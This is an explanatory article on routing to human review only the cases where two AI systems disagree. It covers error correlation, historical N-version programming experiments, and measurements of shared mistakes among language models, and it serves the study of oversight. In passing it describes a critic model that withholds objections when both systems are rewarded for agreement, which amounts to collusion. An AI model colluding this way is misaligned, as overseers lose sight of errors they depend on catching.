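# Human review of only the cases on which two opposed AI systems disagree

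## How the scheme works and where it came from

Disagreement-only escalation is a rule for dividing work between AI systems and people. Two systems process the same case. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a human decides. The human sees only a fraction of the cases, ideally the fraction that contains most of the mistakes. Researchers have tried this rule, or close variants, on photographs, car steering and the screening of scientific abstracts. It is an obvious candidate for high-volume work, such as reviewing insurance claims or reported social media posts.

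In a hypothetical example, a homeowner claims $4,000 for water damage to a kitchen floor. The policy covers a pipe that bursts but not one that has leaked for months. The insurer gives the claim form, the photographs and the plumber's invoice to two AI systems, and each returns either "pay" or "refuse". Both return "pay", so the insurer sends the money the same afternoon without anyone there opening the file.

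Now suppose the invoice mentions corrosion. One system still returns "pay", but the other treats corrosion as a sign of a slow leak and returns "refuse". The claim goes to an adjuster, who phones the plumber, learns that the joint gave way overnight, and pays. A claim like this, on which the two systems differ, is a disputed case, and the adjuster's decision on it is the adjudication. The claim that went straight to payment was an agreed case. (Insurers already split their work in a roughly similar way. According to *What is AI claims processing?*, a guide from insurance.com, AI speeds up routine claims while adjusters keep high-value losses, appeals and disputed claims, though "disputed" there has its ordinary sense of a quarrel over the claim.)

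A yes/no case can come out in four ways:

| System A | System B | What the insurer sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement | The right answer stands |
| Wrong | Right | Disagreement | A human decides |
| Right | Wrong | Disagreement | A human decides |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement | The wrong answer stands |

The top and bottom rows look the same to the insurer. If the pipe had leaked since spring and both systems missed it, the insurer would get two "pay" answers and a log entry identical to that of a sound claim. This is a false agreement, in which both systems give the same wrong answer and so no human sees the case. Recognising one requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of both systems. Under the rule, people look for the ground truth only in disputed cases. To check the rest, an insurer has to do something extra, such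 as send a random selection of agreed cases, called an audit sample, to human review.

### Three ways to build the pair

The strength of the evidence from an agreement depends on how the designer sets up the two systems. In the simplest arrangement, they answer separately and neither has access to the other's output. A match is then evidence that the answer is correct, because the systems will make the same mistake only by chance or because something pushed both towards it. The strength of that evidence depends on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how far the two systems' errors fall on the same cases. A ρ of 0 means there is no linear association between the two sets of errors, and a higher ρ means the systems share more errors.

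A designer can instead assign the systems opposite sides, so that one argues for paying the claim and the other for refusing it. The human then learns nothing about the case from their disagreement, because they were assigned to disagree. The designer therefore needs another way to settle the case. One side may concede, or the two may argue before a judge who decides between them, a protocol known as debate.

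In the remaining arrangement, one system proposes an answer and the other acts as a critic. A human reviews the case only if the critic objects. Because the critic sees the proposed answer before responding, its agreement is probably weaker evidence than a match between two separate answers. If both systems are rewarded when the critic doesn't object, the critic may withhold objections, which is collusion whether or not the systems communicate.

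A critic does not have to write anything. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first model's answer once, and the method measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model's predictions. If they are very improbable, the method flags the answer as likely to be wrong. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this worked better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty, and it required no answer key.

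### Scarce reviewers and error-rich disputes

The scheme is attractive mostly because it saves time and money, for example in systematic reviews, which gather every study on a research question. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* describes good practice as having at least two people screen the titles and abstracts separately, without seeing each other's ratings. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, cite estimates that a whole review takes from six months to well over a year and can cost more than $100,000. They propose the same escalation rule with three language models instead of two. A label stands only when all three models give it, and a human decides the rest. Across six datasets, with models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, all three agreed on about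 four abstracts in five.

In their largest dataset, a majority vote of the three models matched the human rating on 92% of 2,499 abstracts. On the 2,049 abstracts where all three models agreed, it matched on 98%. These figures imply that the majority was wrong on roughly a third of the 450 disputed abstracts and about one in fifty of the agreed ones, so an hour of human reading would catch far more mistakes among the disputed abstracts.

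Some of the answers on which AI systems agree are still wrong, and the share is higher on harder material. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models extract 22 items of information from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. When all four models gave the same answer, it matched the expert reference 85.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% when only three agreed. The mismatch rate for unanimous answers fell from 14.2% to 4.7% when reviewers disregarded differences of wording.

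In ordinary use there is no expert reference, so errors that both systems make are hard to count. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, ran the same model, GPT-5.4, twice in the same way over 1,131 records. The runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible studies that only one run had kept. A human reviewing only the disagreements could have recovered all 29. But the recall figures imply that both runs excluded about 40 other eligible studies, which were found only because other screeners had kept them. If every screener whose choices fed the review excluded a record, nobody read it in full, so its eligibility is unknown.

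### Human computers and learning machines

The idea is much older than AI. When "computer" was a job, the people who managed mathematical tables had two computers work out the same numbers and compared the results. Babbage, the designer of the first calculating engines, described in a letter to the chemist Humphry Davy how the French government had produced its great tables this way. A few skilled calculators worked independently of a much larger group who knew little beyond basic arithmetic, and the skilled group then compared the two sets of figures. Babbage also noted a weakness in the method. Printed tables were full of misprints, and "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors".

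Dionysius Lardner made the point at greater length in *The calculating engine*, an 1834 article on Babbage's project. He thought separate computation was the surest available check on errors, but reported that human computers who worked separately often made "precisely the same error". His best example came from the Astronomical Society's star catalogue. Two people had separately computed the position of the star χ Cephei, and their wrong results agreed in every figure. The man who checked the catalogue did not notice. A third astronomer, Baily, suspected a mistake, recomputed the position and got the same wrong number. He found the error only by accident, when he went over the calculation again. All three had made it without copying from one another, because the calculation had a place where people tended to go wrong.

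Machine learning researchers developed a similar rule for a different purpose. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2011) describes co-testing, a method for training classifiers without having a person label thousands of examples. Co-testing trains two learners on different features of the same items, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. A person then labels only "contention points", the items on which the learners differ. Two different labels cannot both be right, so the person's label always corrects at least one learner.

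Theorists studied what they could infer from the disputed items about errors in the items no one reviews. Muslea and colleagues recount a result by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester: if the two sets of features are independent, and each is enough to learn the task, then the share of disputed items is an upper limit on the learners' error rate. The later *Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2010) uses a weaker condition, that the number of disputed items is at least a fixed fraction of the number on which both learners agree and are wrong. Both results depend on an assumption about false agreements that no one can confirm from the learners' output alone.

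### Arguing Machines

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Jenik and Reimer (2017), a group at MIT, gave an early, clear description of the scheme for modern neural networks and applied it to cars. A 2018 revision of the preprint, and the version that Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019) published under the same title, added a test on photographs. The framework treats a primary system as a black box. A second system does the same task without contact with the first, an arbitrator compares the two outputs, and a human supervisor takes over when the outputs differ by more than a set threshold.

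The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection in which each picture has one correct label out of a thousand. The primary system was ResNet-50 and the secondary was VGG-16, two well-known image-recognition networks. Counting only each network's top choice, ResNet-50 erred on 25.2% of the images and VGG-16 on 29.0%. They disagreed on 11,645 images, 23.3% of the total. No human reviewed these images. Fridman and colleagues assumed a reviewer who is always right, which reduced the error rate to 10.7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen images to that reviewer would have reduced it only to 19.3%.

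ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of the disputed images, so most of the human reviews corrected an error. Those images contained 57.6% of all its errors. This percentage is the pair's coverage, meaning the share of the more accurate system's errors on which the other system disagrees with it. On a more lenient measure, which accepts the correct label among a network's five best guesses, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 8.0% to 2.8%.

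Fridman and colleagues found it surprising that two similar networks, trained on the same data, did not fail in the same way. The published rates fix the full breakdown by subtraction, and it is less encouraging:

| Outcome on ImageNet | Share of images | Human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| Only ResNet-50 right | 8.8% | Yes |
| Only VGG-16 right | 5.0% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different labels | 9.5% | Yes |
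| Both wrong, same label | 10.7% | No |

VGG-16 was also wrong on about four fifths of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have failed together on about 7% of the images, but they did so on about 20%. Most of the errors that came to light were exposed because the networks chose two different wrong labels out of a thousand. That cannot happen when the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", because two wrong answers always match. A yes/no task would have its own error rates, so the figures do not carry over directly, but an insurer should not expect 57.6% coverage based on this experiment. The theorists' upper limit also fails here, because the networks disagreed on 23.3% of the images and each erred on more than that. This is unsurprising, since both worked from the same pixels.

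The car test paired Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, with a network that Fridman and colleagues trained on 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas. They summed the difference between the two steering angles over each second and counted a total above the threshold as a dispute. They then checked whether disputes came just before the 6,500 disengagements in the data, when the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. The network was not very independent of Autopilot, since it had learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot steering.

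The abstract reports that the method predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging. But the body of the paper treats every disengagement as challenging, and the 90.4% is 100% minus an average error rate of 9.6%. That error rate is the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on a sample balanced between disengagement periods and ordinary driving. The paper gives no separate figure for false alarms. If the two rates were about equal, an alarm would have gone off in nearly one in ten seconds of ordinary driving. Disengagement periods, at six seconds each, made up less than 3% of the driving, so about four in five alarms would have been false. That might be tolerable for a warning light, but it would be expensive if an adjuster had to spend a morning on each alarm.

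In the abstract of the revised preprint, which is still on the conference's web page, Fridman and colleagues wrote that disagreement is enough "to arbitrarily improve the accuracy" of the whole pipeline if a human supervises the disputes. They rightly dropped "arbitrarily" from the published abstract. On one reading, the word holds for steering, because lowering the threshold for disagreement sends more seconds of driving to the human, until the human is driving the whole time. Labels have no threshold to lower because they either match or don't, so once the reviewer has settled every dispute there is nothing left to escalate.

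On ImageNet, the error rate after review was 10.7%, or about 5,350 photographs, and on each of these both networks had agreed on the same wrong label. The networks agreed on 76.7% of the images, so about one agreed label in seven was wrong. A more careful reviewer could not have lowered the error rate, because the experiment already assumed a perfect one. The disputed images would not have revealed the remaining errors either, and an operator who watched the reviewer correct thousands of mistakes might well have concluded that the scheme was catching nearly everything. Fridman and colleagues could count the remaining errors only because ImageNet comes with an answer key, and an insurer has no such key for the claims it has already paid.

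## How many errors remain when both systems agree

An insurer could calculate how many false agreements it has if it knew how often each system errs and how much their errors overlap. As the overlap grows, people review fewer cases and more mistakes get through.

### From two error rates to a joint error rate

Suppose system A is wrong on a share p₁ of the cases and system B on a share p₂. If each system scores 1 on every case it gets wrong and 0 on every case it gets right, A's average score is p₁ and B's is p₂. The product of their scores on a case is 1 only when both systems are wrong, so the average product is the joint error rate, the share of cases on which both err.

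The covariance of the two scores is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which here is the joint error rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

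The first term is the share of cases on which both systems would err by coincidence if their errors were independent. The second is the excess due to correlation. (For scores that can only be 0 or 1, a ρ of 0 does mean independence, which is not true of correlations in general.)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same statements, but it considers only false statements, where the only possible error is to accept one. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 insurance claims deserve refusal and both systems pay 130 of those 1,000. The rate of false agreement is 13% by the paper's definition but 1.3% of all cases. The paper's rate leaves out valid claims that both systems refuse, so an insurer that cares about both kinds of mistake has to divide by all the cases.

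Suppose A is wrong on 10% of 10,000 yes/no claims and B is wrong on 8%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the claims, or 80. A alone is wrong on 920 claims and B alone on 720, so a human reviews 1,640 disputes.

If ρ is 0.3, the second term of the formula is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.271, or 2.44%, which raises the number of joint errors from 80 to about 324. A is now wrong alone on 676 claims and B on 476, so the number of disputes falls to 1,152. Each system is as accurate as before, but four times as many errors escape review. A manager who judged the scheme by its staffing costs would still prefer this second pair, because its review queue is 30% shorter.

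Whatever the correlation, B cannot share more errors than it makes, so the joint error rate is at most the smaller of the two error rates. Here that means 800 claims. The rate also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, but this matters only for systems so bad that their error rates add up to more than 100%. Coverage follows directly for yes/no cases:

coverage = 1 − (joint error rate ÷ the smaller of p₁ and p₂)

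If the systems' errors are independent, A exposes 90% of B's mistakes, but at a ρ of 0.3 it exposes only 59.5%. The table covers the same two systems up to the highest correlation their error rates allow. Its last column gives the number of joint errors an insurer would infer from the disputes if it assumed independence.

| ρ | Both wrong | Disputes | Coverage | Both wrong, as inferred from the disputes |
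|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1,640 | 90.0% | 80 |
| 0.1 | 161 | 1,478 | 79.9% | 63 |
| 0.3 | 324 | 1,152 | 59.5% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 568 | 664 | 29.0% | 11 |
| 0.88 (maximum) | 800 | 200 | 0% | 0 |

In the bottom row, A makes all of B's errors and 200 more. The reviewers see only those 200 claims, find A wrong on each, and have no evidence that B makes any errors.

The maximum of 0.88 depends on these error rates, which makes ρ easy to misread. If one system errs on 20% of cases and the other on 2%, ρ cannot exceed 0.29. At that value, the worse system shares all of the better one's errors and coverage is zero, even though a correlation of 0.29 looks modest. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a fraction of its maximum. For the insurer's pair, a ρ of 0.3 is about a third of the maximum.

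Even so, at a ρ of 0.3, reviewing the disputes leaves less than half as many errors as reviewing the same number of cases at random. If the insurer used B alone and a reviewer who is always right checked 1,152 of its answers at random, about 708 errors would remain. If the reviewer checked the 1,152 disputes instead, 324 would remain.

### What the disputes reveal about the agreed cases

The insurer does not know p₁, p₂ or ρ and has only the adjudications. If these are all correct, A alone was wrong on 676 claims, B alone was wrong on 476, and the two agreed on the other 8,848. The insurer could estimate p₁, p₂ and the number of shared errors by assuming that the systems err independently, but that assumption may be wrong.

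If the two systems' errors are independent, the number of claims both get wrong times the number both get right equals the number only A gets wrong times the number only B gets wrong, which is 676 × 476, or 321,776. The two unknown numbers must also add up to 8,848. This gives about 37 joint errors, but the true number is 324. The insurer would also conclude that A errs on 7.1% of claims and B on 5.1%, both well below the true rates.

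Down the table, the estimate also falls from 80 to 0 as the true number of joint errors rises from 80 to 800, because correlated errors leave fewer disputes to extrapolate from. Even with ten million claims instead of ten thousand, the insurer would get a very precise estimate that was still about a ninth of the true number. The counts of disputes are compatible with any number of false agreements from 0 to 8,848. Narrowing that range requires other information, such as an audit sample or, as Gorbett and colleagues propose, a search for cases in which both systems contradict themselves.

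### More than two answers, and answers that are numbers

When both systems are wrong on a yes/no case, they must agree, so the error goes unreviewed, but with more possible answers they can give different wrong answers, which sends the case to a human. Suppose each claim goes into one of five categories and both systems are again wrong on 324 claims. If their wrong answers were spread evenly and independently across the four wrong categories, they would match a quarter of the time. The systems would then agree on 81 of the errors, and a human would review the other 243.

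Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the possible labels. The two networks in the Arguing Machines test had 999 wrong labels available for each photograph, yet they gave the same one in just over half of their joint errors. A long list of possible answers therefore exposes fewer joint errors than its length suggests, because systems that misread a case often misread it in the same way. Disputes in which both systems are wrong are also harder to adjudicate, since an adjuster who assumes that one system must be right will choose between two wrong answers.

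If the systems return numbers, such as the cost of a repair, the designer needs a threshold for how large a difference counts as a disagreement, as in the steering test. Knight and Leveson describe an early example from the Airbus A310 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two separately written programs controlled the aircraft's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than the threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures.

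A threshold that is too tight produces disputes between answers that are both acceptable. This happened in an earlier software experiment when two programs did the same calculation in a different order and their rounding differed. Knight and Leveson avoided this problem in their experiment by giving all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers.

Changing the threshold does not reveal an error that both systems share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models each score from a panel of judges as the sum of the true quality, a bias common to all the judges, biases specific to the judge or the panel, and chance variation. Averaging the scores reduces the judges' separate errors but not the errors they share. The same model can also describe a threshold on the difference between two systems' scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels both the true quality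 and the shared error, so the difference depends only on the errors that the systems do not share.

Suppose both of the insurer's systems rely on an old price list that makes their repair estimates $600 too low. Each system also has its own error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of $200. If a human reviews every claim on which the two estimates differ by more than $500, about 8% of claims are reviewed. Lowering the threshold to $100 raises this to about 72%, but the estimates for the other 28% are still $600 too low on average. The percentages would be the same if the price list were correct, so the insurer would learn nothing about the list from the number of disagreements.

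### Why separate work still produces shared errors

Having two teams build the systems without any contact does not ensure a ρ near zero. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make independent errors in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer runs all the versions and compares or votes on their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, showed why even perfect isolation between the teams does not ensure this.

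Their model gives each case a difficulty, θ. This is the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on that case. Pick two programs separately and at random. On a case of known difficulty, they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ × θ. But nobody knows in advance which case will come next, so the rate that matters is the average of θ² over all cases. By the definition of variance, that average is:

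joint failure rate = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical single program. The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all cases that can arise are equally hard. So if some cases are harder than others, the programs will tend to fail together, even if the programmers did not share a textbook or a teacher.

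Suppose θ is 0.02 on 90% of cases and 0.5 on the other 10%. A typical program then fails on 6.8% of cases. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.46% of cases, but here they both fail on 2.5%, more than five times as many. In this example ρ is about 0.33, slightly higher than in the insurer's example, and the correlation comes entirely from the hard cases.

When humans review only disagreements, the average error rate among agreed cases understates the risk on hard cases. In an example with 10,000 yes/no cases, 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. The two programs agree on about 8,650 of the easy cases, and both are wrong on fewer than four of those. They agree on 500 of the hard cases, and both are wrong on 250. Their agreement is therefore almost always correct on easy cases but correct only half the time on hard ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain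 in *Modelling software design diversity* that when one program fails, the case "is probably a difficult demand", so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the example, the chance that the second program fails rises from 6.8% to 37% when the first has failed.

Systems that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than independence predicts, because the variance in difficulty across cases can be large compared with the square of a small average failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an assumed spread of difficulty in which a typical program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion runs, but with the assumed spread, reaching that rate took seventeen programs.

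The error correlation ρ can differ between false claims and all claims, so a value measured only on false claims should not be applied to all cases. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and each system errs on 40% of false claims and 2% of valid ones. Even if the two systems' errors are independent within each group, ρ over all claims is about 0.24, because both systems err more often on false claims.

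### Building the second system differently on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both programs come from the same population, so the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. The joint failure rate becomes:

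joint failure rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how much this could help, suppose the difficulties are still 0.02 and 0.5, but the tenth of cases that is hard for method A doesn't overlap with the tenth that is hard for method B. Each program still fails on 6.8% of cases. Out of 10,000 cases, joint failures fall from 254 to 23, half the 46 expected if failures were independent. Disputes rise from about 850 to about 1,310. The insurer gets fewer false agreements but a longer review queue, a tradeoff it presumably wanted when it bought two systems.

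Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they called the one experimental example they cite "rather a contrived one". They were more optimistic about a weaker result. Two methods will always differ somewhat in which cases are hard for them, and if the versions are equally reliable, some difference is better on average than none. But the theory concerns averages over many programs that might have existed, so the dependence that remains has to be measured for the particular pair.

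The condition that the versions be equally reliable is important. Suppose the insurer replaces system A with an unusual system that errs on 20% of claims, and the correlation with B falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Joint errors then rise from 324 to 377 and disputes from 1,152 to 2,046, so the insurer reviews more claims and misses more errors. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning to a manager choosing development methods, and Gorbett and colleagues repeat it for language models.

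### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Before the 1980s experiments, the case for independence rested largely on intuition, and some tests could not have contradicted it. Some engineers had argued that having two versions of a program would make testing easy, because they could run both on huge numbers of inputs and take the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. This method applies disagreement-only escalation to software testing. Knight and Leveson pointed out that two earlier experiments had scored their programs this way, so the researchers might have missed any error the programs shared.

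In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, published in full in 1986, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence problem. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 yes/no outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

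Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been only about 126, based on the published test statistic (z = 100.51). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs in the paper's table reaches the upper limit. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. Independent programs with those failure rates would have averaged 0.3 joint failures. If the two wrong outputs matched each time, comparing the programs would have exposed none of version 8's errors.

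The shared mistakes had ordinary causes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task they had found hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead one to expect this similarity.

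Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and said their own, more disciplined projects had produced very few identical faults. In one of these projects, programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

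In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, although they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults in different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test for that. Knight and Leveson clearly had the better of the argument about independence. A later NASA study at four universities, whose researchers included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

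One criticism that matters for human review is Mark Joseph's complaint that the experiment counted programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson could reasonably reply that a missile-defence system has nobody to ask, so having no answer is also a failure. For an insurer, two different wrong outputs are a success because the disagreement sends the case to an adjuster. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of false agreements. The true number may be close to that limit, because the results did not change when Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 outputs. That would be surprising if the failing programs had usually been wrong about different outputs.

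The experiment's reputation tends to obscure how much redundancy helped. Knight and Leveson report that majority votes among three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single versions. Littlewood and colleagues emphasize this improvement, but caution that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The improvement was also much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

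### The experiment again, with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with AI systems instead of the students. They used the same specification and varied the coding agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It occurred in all three languages and with several agents.

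Voting also reduced the average number of failures here, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times. In each of the three languages, the number of inputs on which programs failed together was also 419. Voting seems to have removed nearly all of the isolated failures and left a set of shared ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on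 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary ones. This fits the idea that separate systems fail together on hard cases, although the study tested programs, not decisions about individual claims.

Learning from the disputes may not reduce the shared errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, where each version becomes more reliable but the versions may become less diverse. Knight and Leveson likewise suspected that common faults are the most likely to survive testing. The insurer could easily run into a version of this problem if it uses its adjudications to improve its systems, because they contain only the mistakes that one system made alone.

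Suppose the insurer's engineers use the adjudications to eliminate half of the mistakes revealed by the disputes, but none of the joint errors. A's error rate drops from 10% to 6.6% and B's from 8% to 5.6%. The number of disputes halves, to 576. All 324 joint errors remain, so ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and coverage falls from 59.5% to 42%. If the insurer repeated its estimate from the remaining disputes, again assuming independence, it would estimate about nine false agreements.

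## Shared training data and other sources of identical mistakes

Two independently written programs can fail on the same cases merely because some cases are harder than others. Language models may also share errors because their developers use much of the same web text, often build on the same base model, sometimes train one model on another's answers, and adjust the result with similar human ratings. An insurer may also give its two systems the same inaccurate invoice. Researchers have often measured how much models' errors overlap, but they have seldom isolated a cause.

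### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made one of the largest measurements of how often models make the same mistake. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

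Those percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. Over all questions, the average pair gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of HELM and 17.7% of the Hugging Face set, according to Gorbett and colleagues, who cite the study. Together, the figures imply that both models were wrong on roughly 15% of HELM questions. On about two fifths of those, they chose different wrong options, so a human would have seen the question. If two systems can only answer "pay" or "refuse", they always agree when both are wrong, so a human would never see those cases.

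Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs matched most often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

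Accurate models' wrong answers may match more often because these models avoid the easy mistakes and miss only questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions in a hard multiple-choice test on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. On six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, though. All 37 models failed on 160 questions, and Bradley thought the key was usually right.

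Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore defined Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

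CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement, take one question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The sum is the chance that an answer drawn from each model would match. Then average over all the questions. For the chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose that they spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If every question has k options, the models match with probability

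chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

Two models that each assign 80% probability to the right answer on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. When a task has only two answers and the models give definite ones, CAPA behaves much like ρ. For the insurer's pair with a ρ of 0.3, CAPA is also about 0.3.

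Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability among popular frontier models. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their simpler measure, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Upgrading to better models can still reduce false agreements. If the insurer upgrades both systems, halving their error rates to 5% and 4%, while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, false agreements in 10,000 claims fall from 324 to about 234. But coverage also falls, from 59.5% to 42%, so each remaining error is more likely to escape review.

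Similarity also affects a critic, which sees another system's answer and judges it. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. A large Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a key (41% against 51%). All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. An insurer that uses a critic similar to its first system should therefore expect too few objections.

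### What a panel's agreement is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models erred on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

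effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Two judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4. The result for nine judges was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sentence datasets and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from independent judges with the same error rates would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli fairly concludes that unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks, but the results are better for disagreement-only escalation than for voting. The judges were unanimously wrong on only 29 pairs. If a reviewer who is always right had settled the 681 pairs on which they disagreed, the error rate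 would have been 2.9%, compared with 28% for both the majority vote and the best single judge. The reviewer would have had to read about two thirds of the pairs.

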